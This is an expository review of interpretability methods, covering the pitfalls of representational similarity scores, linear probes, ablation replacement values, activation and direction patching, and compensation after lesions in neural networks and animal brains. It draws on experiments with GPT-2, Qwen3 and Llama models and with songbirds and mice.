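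Like stretching and copying, rotating neurons' preferred directions can make distance comparisons misleading. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) consider four neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. If the preferred directions coincide with four test inputs, each input activates one neuron, and the six distances between pairs of activation patterns are all 1.41. If all the preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally, and neighbouring inputs are 1 apart while opposite ones are still 1.41 apart. A linear decoder can recover the direction perfectly in both cases. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth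 point out that the two arrangements are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, but for those tasks the difference in distances doesn't matter.

### How far function and representation can separate

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for two-layer networks without a nonlinear function. The hidden representation is $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

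$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

so one can change the hidden vectors from $h$ to $Qh$, compensate in the second layer, and leave every output alone. The stretched unit is the case where $Q$ multiplies one coordinate by ten. Braun and colleagues had enough freedom to arrange the hidden vectors of a set of items in the shape of an elephant. Function and representation also come apart in the other direction, because two networks with identical hidden vectors compute different functions if their second layers differ.

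The same is possible in a nonlinear network. Braun and colleagues took one with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits, and changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted class of every training image to stay the same throughout.

Ordinary training doesn't aim at elephants, so it matters which of the possible solutions it favours. In the linear networks, neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs narrows the choice of representation enough, essentially because both depend only on the product $W_2 W_1$. Noise in the weights does narrow it, and a single hidden unit shows why. Suppose that the unit has activation $h$ and outgoing weight $w$, and that independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs both. The expected squared error in the unit's contribution is roughly

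$$\sigma^2 (h^2 + w^2)$$

With $h = w = 1$, the error is $2\sigma^2$. After the tenfold stretch, $h = 10$ and $w = 0.1$, so the error is about $100\sigma^2$, fifty times as large. Braun and colleagues prove that the linear networks most robust to such noise have the smallest hidden activations and outgoing weights taken together. For a given training set, these networks all have the same table of similarities between inputs.

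Robust networks that have learned the same task must have matching representations, but matching representations still don't imply the same function. For example, if one network learns to label cats "cat" and dogs "dog", and another learns the swapped labels, their most robust solutions have identical similarity tables. In experiments with nonlinear networks, versions with stretched or useless extra units lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals. Versions with copied units held up better because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Pressure for robustness may therefore do little to remove copies, which disturb RSA and CKA as much as stretching does.

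### Scores for networks trained in the usual way

Early evidence that this happens without anyone arranging it came from recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of them. One task was to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. A score based on CCA grouped the networks by architecture and nonlinear function, yet almost all of them solved the task in the same way, with eight stable states, one for each combination of signals, and similar transitions between the states. This agreement looks a little neater than it was, because the comparison left out the networks, fewer than 10%, that had an unusual number of stable states. In another task, an untrained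 and a trained network could score as more similar than two trained networks with different nonlinear functions.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that arises even when comparing networks of the same design. Its example is a small network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about strings of zeros and ones. The answer to the easy question was a linear function of the input, and the answer to the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for only about 5%. The average squared distance between the network's representations of two inputs is twice the total variance, so the easy feature contributes about ten times as much as the hard one to the squared distances that RSA uses.

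RSA therefore rated this network as very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. In another comparison, networks that had learned several hard questions resembled one another less than they resembled networks that had learned only easy ones. So the networks with the most similar representations do not necessarily compute the most similar functions.

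Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn simple features first, and the gap narrowed when the experimenters taught the hard feature first. Another part arises because a network can compute the hard feature in several ways that no linear map converts into one another. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, found similar biases towards features that were common in the data, and biases that depended on a feature's position in the output sequence. This matters for studies of narrow behaviours, because whatever makes a language model prefer "Mary" to "John" probably accounts for a small share of a layer's variance. Two models could therefore have a CKA close to 1 and still choose names in different ways.

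The most recent critique concerns how a layer divides its work among its units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small image networks on handwritten digits, with and without an extra term that pushed units preferring the same digit towards similar responses. Accuracy stayed at about 98%. They compared 20 networks of each kind with the ordinary design:

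| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how units group by their responses | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last row is a measure they propose, which treats each unit as a point and compares the shapes of the two clouds of points. The networks also showed differences that do not depend on this measure. In the second convolutional layer, units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to one another, and accuracy on heavily blurred images averaged 28% instead of 32%.

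RSA and CKA were bound to miss some of this, because both ignore rotations, and a rotation can spread a feature from one unit across all the units in a layer. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had established this limitation, and that the scores were not designed to show that two networks share a circuit. Their experiment adds a case in which the organisation was deliberately changed and the scores hardly moved. It doesn't prove that the two kinds of network use different circuits, because they did not trace a circuit in either. The extra term also sharpened the units' tuning and altered their connections, so the loss of accuracy on blurred images could have come from any of these changes.

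### Training a probe

Decoding starts from a particular variable instead of the overall arrangement of inputs. To find out whether a layer registers that a name has occurred before, an analyst collects texts, records the layer's activation vector $h_i$ at each name, and labels it $z_i = 1$ if the name is a repetition and 0 if not. The probe is a list of weights $w$, plus a constant if the data aren't centred. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, describe a standard way of fitting it to $M$ examples, which is to minimise

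$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} (z_i - w \cdot h_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the average squared error, and the second penalises large weights. For yes-or-no labels, many researchers use logistic regression, which fits a probability instead. The analyst then tests the probe on texts it wasn't fitted to, preferably with new names, so that it can't succeed by memorising which names were often repeated. As with descriptions of units, the accuracy means little unless the analyst knows how common repetitions are.

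Harvey and colleagues show that CKA summarises many such decoders. Suppose we assign a random target value to every input, fit a linear decoder to each of the two layers, and average the agreement between their outputs over many random targets. If the only penalty is on the size of the weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA. These decoders rely mostly on directions in which the activations vary a lot. The average is also a poor guide to agreement on any particular target, such as whether a name is repeated.

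A probe can therefore find features that a similarity score misses. In the network with the easy and the hard question, the output layer is a linear decoder and gets both answers right, so a linear probe could recover the hard feature even though it accounts for only 5% of the variance. But the analyst has to know which feature to look for.

The choice of probe also matters. If a layer in the earlier example of two cues and two rules has one unit for the cue and one for the rule, a linear probe for whether they match gets at most three of the four cases right. A probe with its own hidden layer can get all four right, but it may have computed the match itself, so its success doesn't show that the network does. Linear probes are popular partly because they look for information in a form that the next layer could easily use, but they can miss information that a network does use. Lampinen and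 colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step of the calculation is correct, although no simple decoder could read the numbers at any point. The technique is too slow for most practical purposes, so trained networks are unlikely to work this way, but it shows that a network could compute something even if no probe finds it.

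### Decodable information that the network ignores

High probe accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the decoded variable either. If a layer has two units and the next layer gives the second a weight of zero, a probe may read a variable perfectly from the second unit even though that unit has no effect on the next layer. Activations retain much information about the input that the task doesn't require, and probes can be accurate even on networks with random weights.

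In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that probes can recover properties a language model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which certain grammatical properties, such as tense, did not help. Probes could still recover these properties, and much of the information came from the word vectors the models started with rather than from the training task. In artificial tasks, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it varied randomly, independently of the answer.

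In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested directly whether BERT uses the properties that probes can read. They trained a linear probe to read a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, removed the direction the probe relied on, and repeated both steps until no linear probe could recover the property. They then measured how much this worsened BERT's word predictions, compared with removing the same number of random directions. How accurately a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

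Nobody can erase a direction from a person's brain activity, so Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) tested whether the category information decoded from it predicted behaviour in a study of human vision. They reasoned that if the brain uses this information, people should find objects far from the classifier's boundary easier to categorise and so respond to them faster. Only some of the decodable information predicted behaviour, and the link was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex. An equivalent test in a language model would check whether the probe's output predicts the margin between "Mary" and "John" from one sentence to the next. This test takes little computation and can expose an irrelevant variable, but the probe's output and the margin could also be correlated because both depend on something else.

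Lampinen and colleagues describe a pragmatic standard that many researchers now accept. A pattern of activity counts as representing something if people can reliably decode it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. To apply this standard to a probe, the analyst fits it, tests it on new data, changes the activations along the probe's direction, and compares the effect with that of equal-sized changes in random directions. The analyst should also check that unrelated behaviour stays intact, because the direction may carry other information.

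This is much better than accuracy alone, but like the experiments Lindsay proposes, it doesn't test anything the analyst's tools have overlooked. A strong intervention can also mask other routes to the same answer, so an analyst may conclude that the one they found is the only one.

Some uses of probes need no claim about mechanism. A classifier that uses a model's activations to flag harmful text is useful if it flags the right texts, whether or not the model itself uses the same information. Its accuracy may drop on new kinds of text, so its users need to test it on those.

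### What similarity scores can support

Similarity scores are good at finding correspondences that can be checked in another way. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match up the layers of networks trained from different random starts, where earlier scores failed. Raghu and colleagues (2017), as described by Barrett and colleagues, used a CCA-based score to compare a network with itself at different stages of training. The lower layers settled much earlier than the higher ones. Whatever the layers compute, this suggested that freezing the lower ones partway through would speed up training.

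*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for going further. It proves that if two networks solve a hard enough task without any superfluous units, and a linear map converts one network's representation into the other's at two successive layers, then their units in the earlier layer must correspond one to one, apart from rescaling. The proof uses the bend that appears in the next layer's activations where a unit switches from zero to a positive value. A linear map can't remove this bend, so the other network must have a matching one. A second theorem extends the match backwards from the output layer to earlier ones. In transformers, the one-to-one match holds for MLP neurons and attention heads but not for the coordinates of the residual stream.

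Even this theory doesn't justify using RSA and CKA in their usual form. It matches units one to one but allows them to be stretched or copied, and Yamins and Nayebi note that such differences can make the similarity tables of functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different. They expect linear regression from one network to the other to be a better guide to behaviour among networks that perform well. Bo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite, but their collection included many networks with random weights, to which the theory doesn't apply. It is also uncertain whether large trained networks come close to having no superfluous units, a question Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work.

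*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input. This is compatible with Braun's result, though it sounds contrary, because the two define their terms differently. In the 2026 paper, two representations are similar if they are equally good for reconstructing the input, and functional similarity concerns the information available for a task. The result does not establish whether later layers use that information, or use it in the same way.

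The scores also don't show how a network will respond to further training. In *The Geometry of Updates* (2026), Sweeney proves that two tasks can produce identical activations but require changes to the output layer that have nothing in common. The change for each example is the activation multiplied by the error in the output, and the scores leave out the errors. One test with a language model kept the prompts fixed and varied only the words used as labels. Choosing the best task to train on first using activation-based scores was right only 20% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 67% for a method that included the errors.

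When a claim is about a circuit, a high score is mainly a reason to look for the same circuit at the matching place in a second model. A low score needs checking before it is taken to mean that the models work differently. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation would bring every score in the two-unit example back to 1, but it wouldn't remove copies and would magnify units that carry only faint noise. Scores between retrained versions of the same network show how much disagreement to expect from the random start alone. If two models still differ after these checks, they arrange their inputs differently, and the analyst needs interventions to find out whether this affects what they do.

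## Removing a component: what to put in its place

Similarity scores and probes don't show whether a network depends on what they find, so analysts turn to ablation. They have to replace the ablated component's output with some value, because later layers take it as part of their input, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value to use. Zero, an average and a value from another sentence each give a different comparison with the intact network, so the same neurons can look essential with one replacement and irrelevant with another.

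### Zero, average, borrowed and learned values

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's activation on an input $x$ into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over some set of inputs and $\delta(x)$ is the departure from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

Suppose a unit's activation is 6 on sentences with a repeated name and 4 on equally common sentences without one, so its average is 5. Setting it to 5 removes the information about repetition and leaves the constant part. Setting it to 0 removes the same information, but also gives the later layers a value they never received in training. If those layers only work when the unit's activation is roughly 5, the model may fail for reasons unrelated to names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero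 "an arbitrary value to the model" for this reason. The unit never takes the value 5 either, but 5 is much closer to its normal values.

The information that mean ablation leaves in place also depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over sentences about two people may keep the information that the text is about people, while an average over many kinds of text would remove most of that too.

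Replacing a component's activation with zero or with its mean $\mu$ has similar effects when $\mu$ is near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units in seven language models both ways and compared the losses in accuracy across grammatical tasks. In five models, whose average activations were close to zero, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating five selected heads reduced performance on school maths problems by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages. Ablating five random heads reduced it by about 6%.

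*Thinking Sparks!* kept to zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it tried often hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. This is a practical reason, but a sharper contrast between heads isn't necessarily a better measure of what they contribute, because zero ablation may separate them by the size of the constant part of their outputs.

Resampling replaces the activation with its value on another input drawn at random. For the invented unit this gives 4 or 6, both normal values. Half the time nothing changes, and otherwise the unit signals the wrong kind of sentence. Resampling therefore both removes information about the real input and inserts misleading information, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call "deletion" and "spoofing". The new value may also conflict with the rest of the network, for instance when this unit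 signals that no name has occurred twice while other units signal that one has. Each activation is then normal, but the combination may never have occurred in training.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson learn the replacement. Their optimal ablation holds the component at the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. A single constant for all inputs can't carry information about any particular one. Nor can any other replacement chosen without regard to the input do less damage on average, because the average damage over many values can't be lower than the damage from the best of them. Any extra damage from zero, the mean or resampling therefore comes from the value that the analyst put in.

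That extra damage can be most of the total. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences with the right name, ablating its attention heads and MLP layers one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. A ranking of components by zero ablation may therefore mostly reflect how much the zeros themselves disrupt the network.

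Optimal ablation can miss components that the network needs. If a component's activation never varies, the best constant to replace it with is that activation itself, so its measured importance is zero even if the network would fail without it. The learned constant may also be a value the component never takes, so low damage doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network is working as usual.

Researchers can measure how unusual a replacement is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, compares it with activations from ordinary runs, using their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

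$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

For a single unit, $D$ is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The library flags values above 2, which is reasonable for one unit but too strict for a whole head. If a head's output has 64 numbers that follow a bell-shaped distribution, even its ordinary activations have a $D$ of about 8. An unusual value also isn't always harmful. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is mainly about "hidden pathways", parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but start to affect the output under an intervention.

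### Choosing the source on purpose

An analyst can also take the replacement from an input chosen to differ in one respect. For example, the Mary and John sentence can be changed to begin "When John and Mary went to the shop", with John still giving the drink. Only the order of the names changes, so the right answer is still "Mary". If a head's output at the last word amounts to "avoid the name that came second" in the original sentence, it would amount to "avoid the name that came first" in the reordered one. Copying that output into the original run should then push the model towards "John". If the head's output amounts to "avoid John" in both sentences, the copy should change nothing. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023), who traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, concluded that the signal was mainly about position.

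Such a patch removes only what differs between the two inputs, so it usually disturbs the network less than a random source does. It also supports a more specific claim. However, someone has to construct matched inputs, and a broad ability such as writing good summaries may have no obvious pair. Li and Janson used patches of this kind, with different names, as the reference for comparing other ablation methods on the name task. Optimal ablation ranked components most similarly to these patches, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and zero ablation least similarly, at 0.59.

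*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two directions of patching. Noising copies an activation from an altered input into the normal run to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising copies the normal activation into the run on the altered input to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same head. If two heads both supply the name and either is enough, noising one leaves the answer correct, but denoising one restores it. If a later component needs both heads, noising either one makes the answer wrong, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. An analyst who tests in only one direction can therefore miss heads that matter. Even when denoising a head restores the answer, that head is sufficient only given whatever the altered input left intact, which is often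 most of the sentence.

The choice of how to alter the input also matters for denoising. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, researchers added random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, then restored one group of layers at a time. No group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% of the lost probability. When Li and Janson replaced the noise with a learned constant, the best group recovered 42.6%, while the average recovery for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The constant gives a much sharper picture of where the fact enters the computation, but nobody knows the true answer, so the sharper picture isn't necessarily correct.

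A patch on one component also doesn't show whether its effect would be the same if another component changed. Suppose that replacing the output of head $B$ changes the margin by 0.5, and that an earlier head $A$ feeds into $B$. If the analyst patches only $A$, then $B$ recomputes its output, so the run doesn't isolate $B$'s effect. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, therefore add two runs in which $A$ is different and $B$ is fixed, once at its normal output and once at its replacement. With $y$ for the margin and a prime for a replaced output, the change in $B$'s effect is

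$$\big[y(A', B') - y(A', B)\big] - \big[y(A, B') - y(A, B)\big]$$

Kadu and colleagues tried this on two heads of the GPT-2 name circuit, one that signals which name to avoid and a later one that copies the other name. In the median run, $B$'s effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so the effect measured in isolation carried over well here. However, they call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

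### One ablation, several measures of damage

The logit difference ignores whatever affects both answers equally. Suppose that "Mary" has a logit of 15, "the" 13 and "John" 12, and that all other tokens are negligible. The probability of "Mary" is then 84%. If an ablation lowers the logits of both names by 4, the logit difference between them is still 3, but "the" becomes the most likely token and the probability of "Mary" falls to 12%. The two measures differ because the component helps the model to produce a name but not to choose between the two.

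An ablation can have a large effect yet barely change the probability when the model is confident. If the model is choosing between only two names and the ablation halves the margin from 10 to 5, the probability of the right name falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Counting changed answers is even less sensitive, because the answer doesn't change until the margin passes zero.

A third option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

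$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the ablation. It is 0 if nothing changes and about 1.5 in the example with "the". It picks up effects that the analyst didn't anticipate, but it also counts changes that are irrelevant to the behaviour, such as a shift from "the" to "a". It doesn't distinguish harm from improvement either. Li and Janson measure damage against the intact model's own predictions, so an ablation that corrected a mistake would count as damage. For a claim about choosing between two names, the logit difference is the natural measure, provided that the analyst also reports the two scores separately.

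### Twelve neurons with almost constant activations

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how much the choice of replacement can change the conclusion. In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay in defence of neurons, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used different neurons in smaller models to examine what such a result establishes.

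In the first of two studies, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", so the margin was between the scores of the two letters. Yavuz selected twelve neurons from two layers, six by measuring the effect of setting each to zero and six by estimating that effect, and intervened on them only at the last token of the prompt.

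| Intervention | Fall in the margin | Conclusion if this were the only test |
|---|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% | The neurons help to answer the question |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | about 0% | The effect is specific to the chosen neurons |
| Use the 12 neurons' values from another capital question | about 0% | The neurons don't matter |
| Use their average over other capital questions | about 0% | The neurons don't matter |

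The results conflict because the neurons' activations were far from zero but nearly constant. Their median magnitude was 2.53, and they typically differed from their own averages by only 0.12. Setting a neuron to zero therefore moved it about twenty times further from its average than it normally strayed. Resampling replaced each value with a nearly identical one, so it could hardly have had an effect. The network needs this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal is related to Paris.

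Other checks would have strengthened the wrong impression. The effects of the single neurons added up almost perfectly across all 4,096 subsets of the group. The same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and one neuron had the strongest effect on every question, even after Yavuz swapped the options. A constant signal is bound to transfer to new inputs, so transfer is weaker evidence for an explanation here than it usually is. The neurons are also unlikely to simply favour one letter, because a fixed push towards "A" would help when "A" is right and hurt when "B" is right. They probably affect how later layers turn the relevant information into an answer.

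The way Yavuz selected the neurons made this outcome more likely. The estimate multiplies a neuron's activation by the sensitivity of the margin to that activation, so it favours neurons with large activations whether or not they vary. The resampling test is also limited because all the replacement values came from other capital questions in the same format. The neurons might carry information that these questions share, such as that the prompt calls for a letter. Resampling values from a different kind of prompt could test that.

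### Patching a direction

If information lies along a direction and not in a single unit, an analyst can patch only that direction. Let $h_B$ be the activation vector on the current input, $h_A$ the vector on the source input and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched vector is

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains $v$ so that the patched model gives the answer the analyst's hypothesis predicts.

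Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed by a route the network never uses. Their smallest example turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes the output $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero. The third unit therefore determines the output. On input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from input 5 along an equal mixture of the first two units changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the analyst had patched the third unit. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the first unit and used it to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

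Real MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 hidden values feed into an output of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on that output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one such layer to carry the position of the names. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% once they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Patching the entire layer increased the difference by 8%, making the right name slightly more likely relative to the wrong one. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, patching a trained direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% without the part that the name-copying heads can't pick up. They concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion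 and the residual one was real, and advised analysts to patch in the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that differences between inputs generally spread into directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction may have a part with no effect. They showed this by applying the test to the third unit of the toy network, which the network uses to compute its output. After they removed the unit's ineffective part, the patch from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

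This calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Restoring the vector to length 1 gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5 again. But the misleading direction passes the test in the same way, since only one direction affects the output of a network with one output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer makes the illusory direction take over the third unit's role.

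Wu and colleagues also objected to measuring the effect by the fractional fall in the logit difference, which can be large while behaviour stays the same, for example when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The MLP patch made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Despite this disagreement, both groups conclude that the MLP layer carries little of the position information.

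In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that the fault is to join two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal computation, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. They accept that a part with no effect isn't a fault in itself. They trained a patch in the language model Pythia-1b that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to hold the "carry the one" step of two-digit addition. Patching it changed the tens digit as expected, but ablating it reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Later components may have compensated, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the subspace doesn't hold the carry step.

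Sutter and colleagues made both patches in the residual stream, so following Makelov's advice is not enough. However, they needed a slightly more flexible method than a plain direction to get consistently strong effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) adds a second precaution, which is to choose subspaces for their independence from one another rather than the size of their effect.

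*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines the size of the effect by comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation vector at the same place, which involves no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In Makelov's residual stream, the whole vector gave 123.6% and the trained direction 140.7%, so the rest must have contributed roughly −17%. The same calculation for the MLP layer gives about −55%. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector just because training selected one that the remaining activations normally oppose. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match a target effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. A higher score is thus not evidence that a direction isolates the information better.

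There is still no settled way to tell whether two directions are unrelated in normal operation. Sutter and colleagues offer conditions they think are sufficient, such as when the grammatical features involved have nothing to do with each other, but they don't offer a general test.

### Matching the replacement to the claim

| Claim | Suitable replacement | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The network needs this component's output in some form | Zero | Repeat with the mean; if the damage disappears, the constant part was responsible |
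| The component's variation across these inputs matters | Mean, resampled value or learned constant | Measure how much the activation varies |
| The component carries a stated piece of information | Value from an input that differs only in that information | Use a source that differs in something else, which should have no effect |
| The component is enough to restore the behaviour | Normal value copied into a run on an altered input | State what the altered input still contains |
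| A direction carries the information | Value from a matched input, along that direction only | Patch the whole vector, ablate the direction, and test on new examples |

The choice of replacement matters even more when an analyst ablates everything outside a proposed circuit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, changing the replacement moved the score from that test by thirty points, compared with seven when only the circuit's own components were ablated.

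Papers should state what replaced the removed component and which inputs the replacement came from. If a paper says only that removing certain neurons changes the answer, readers can't tell whether the network lost information about the question or a constant signal that it always needs. Yavuz notes that the write-up of the *Lion King* demonstration doesn't report how the 18 neurons were removed.

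## When the rest of the network reacts to the damage

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, ablating a component does not isolate what it does, because later components react to the ablation. This can make a dispensable component look essential or hide the role of an important one. Neuroscientists have found both problems in animals.

### Birdsong after silencing and after a lesion

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared temporary and permanent damage to the same brain regions. In zebra finches, a small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which probably generates the timing of the learned song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost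 HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had not simply leaked into HVC.

When the researchers destroyed Nif in other birds, the songs were close to normal as soon as singing resumed two days later, although the earlier evidence had made Nif look essential. The birds had not sung in between, so practice can't explain the recovery. Rats that had learned to press a lever twice with a precise pause between presses showed the same discrepancy. One rat performed badly while its motor cortex was silenced, but as well as before ten days after the researchers had permanently damaged the same region.

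In recordings from four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on one side, HVC activity dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. Over about three days, HVC's activity during song returned to its old pattern. HVC apparently needed Nif's input to stay active enough to work, but did not need any information from Nif to produce the song. Otchy and colleagues call such a role "permissive", as opposed to an "instructive" role, in which a region contributes information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere.

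The twelve nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities may be permissive in this sense. But an ablated network can't recover as the birds did, because its weights stay fixed. Ablation therefore resembles temporary silencing, which exaggerated Nif's role. An analyst could train the damaged network further, but it might then learn a new solution instead of restoring the old one.

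Recovery also doesn't prove that the lost cells did nothing. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches in which researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons in HVC. By the tenth day the song no longer resembled the original, but it later recovered. These birds kept vocalising throughout, so practice may have helped them.

### Regions that cover for each other

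A lesion can hide a region's role when another region makes up for the damage. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) found that activity in mice planning a movement was "remarkably robust" to silencing on one side of the brain, and that either hemisphere could restore the planned movement in the other. This was surprising because the positive feedback that sustains such activity for seconds can also make it sensitive to disturbance. A researcher who silenced only one hemisphere at a time might have concluded that neither mattered.

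Other parts of the motor system behave similarly. According to *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, mice that were waiting to respond coped well when researchers silenced either of two motor areas, but silencing both generally impaired them more. *Methods matter* notes that permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes only a temporary deficit in eye movements, while damage to both causes a lasting one. Each structure has its own direct connection to the circuits that move the eyes.

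In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000), Young, Hilgetag and Scannell simulated damage to a network based on the known connections of the cortex and thalamus. They found that every conventional way of reasoning from lesions could assign a function to the wrong structure. They concluded that knowing the connections is necessary for such inferences but not sufficient.

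### Direct and total effects

In a language model, an analyst can separate the effect of removing a component from the reaction of later components. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when all later components can react. The direct effect is the change when the analyst holds those components at their normal outputs.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because losing a component should also disrupt the later layers that use it. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the ablation, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the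 most likely token lowered it less. At the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score.

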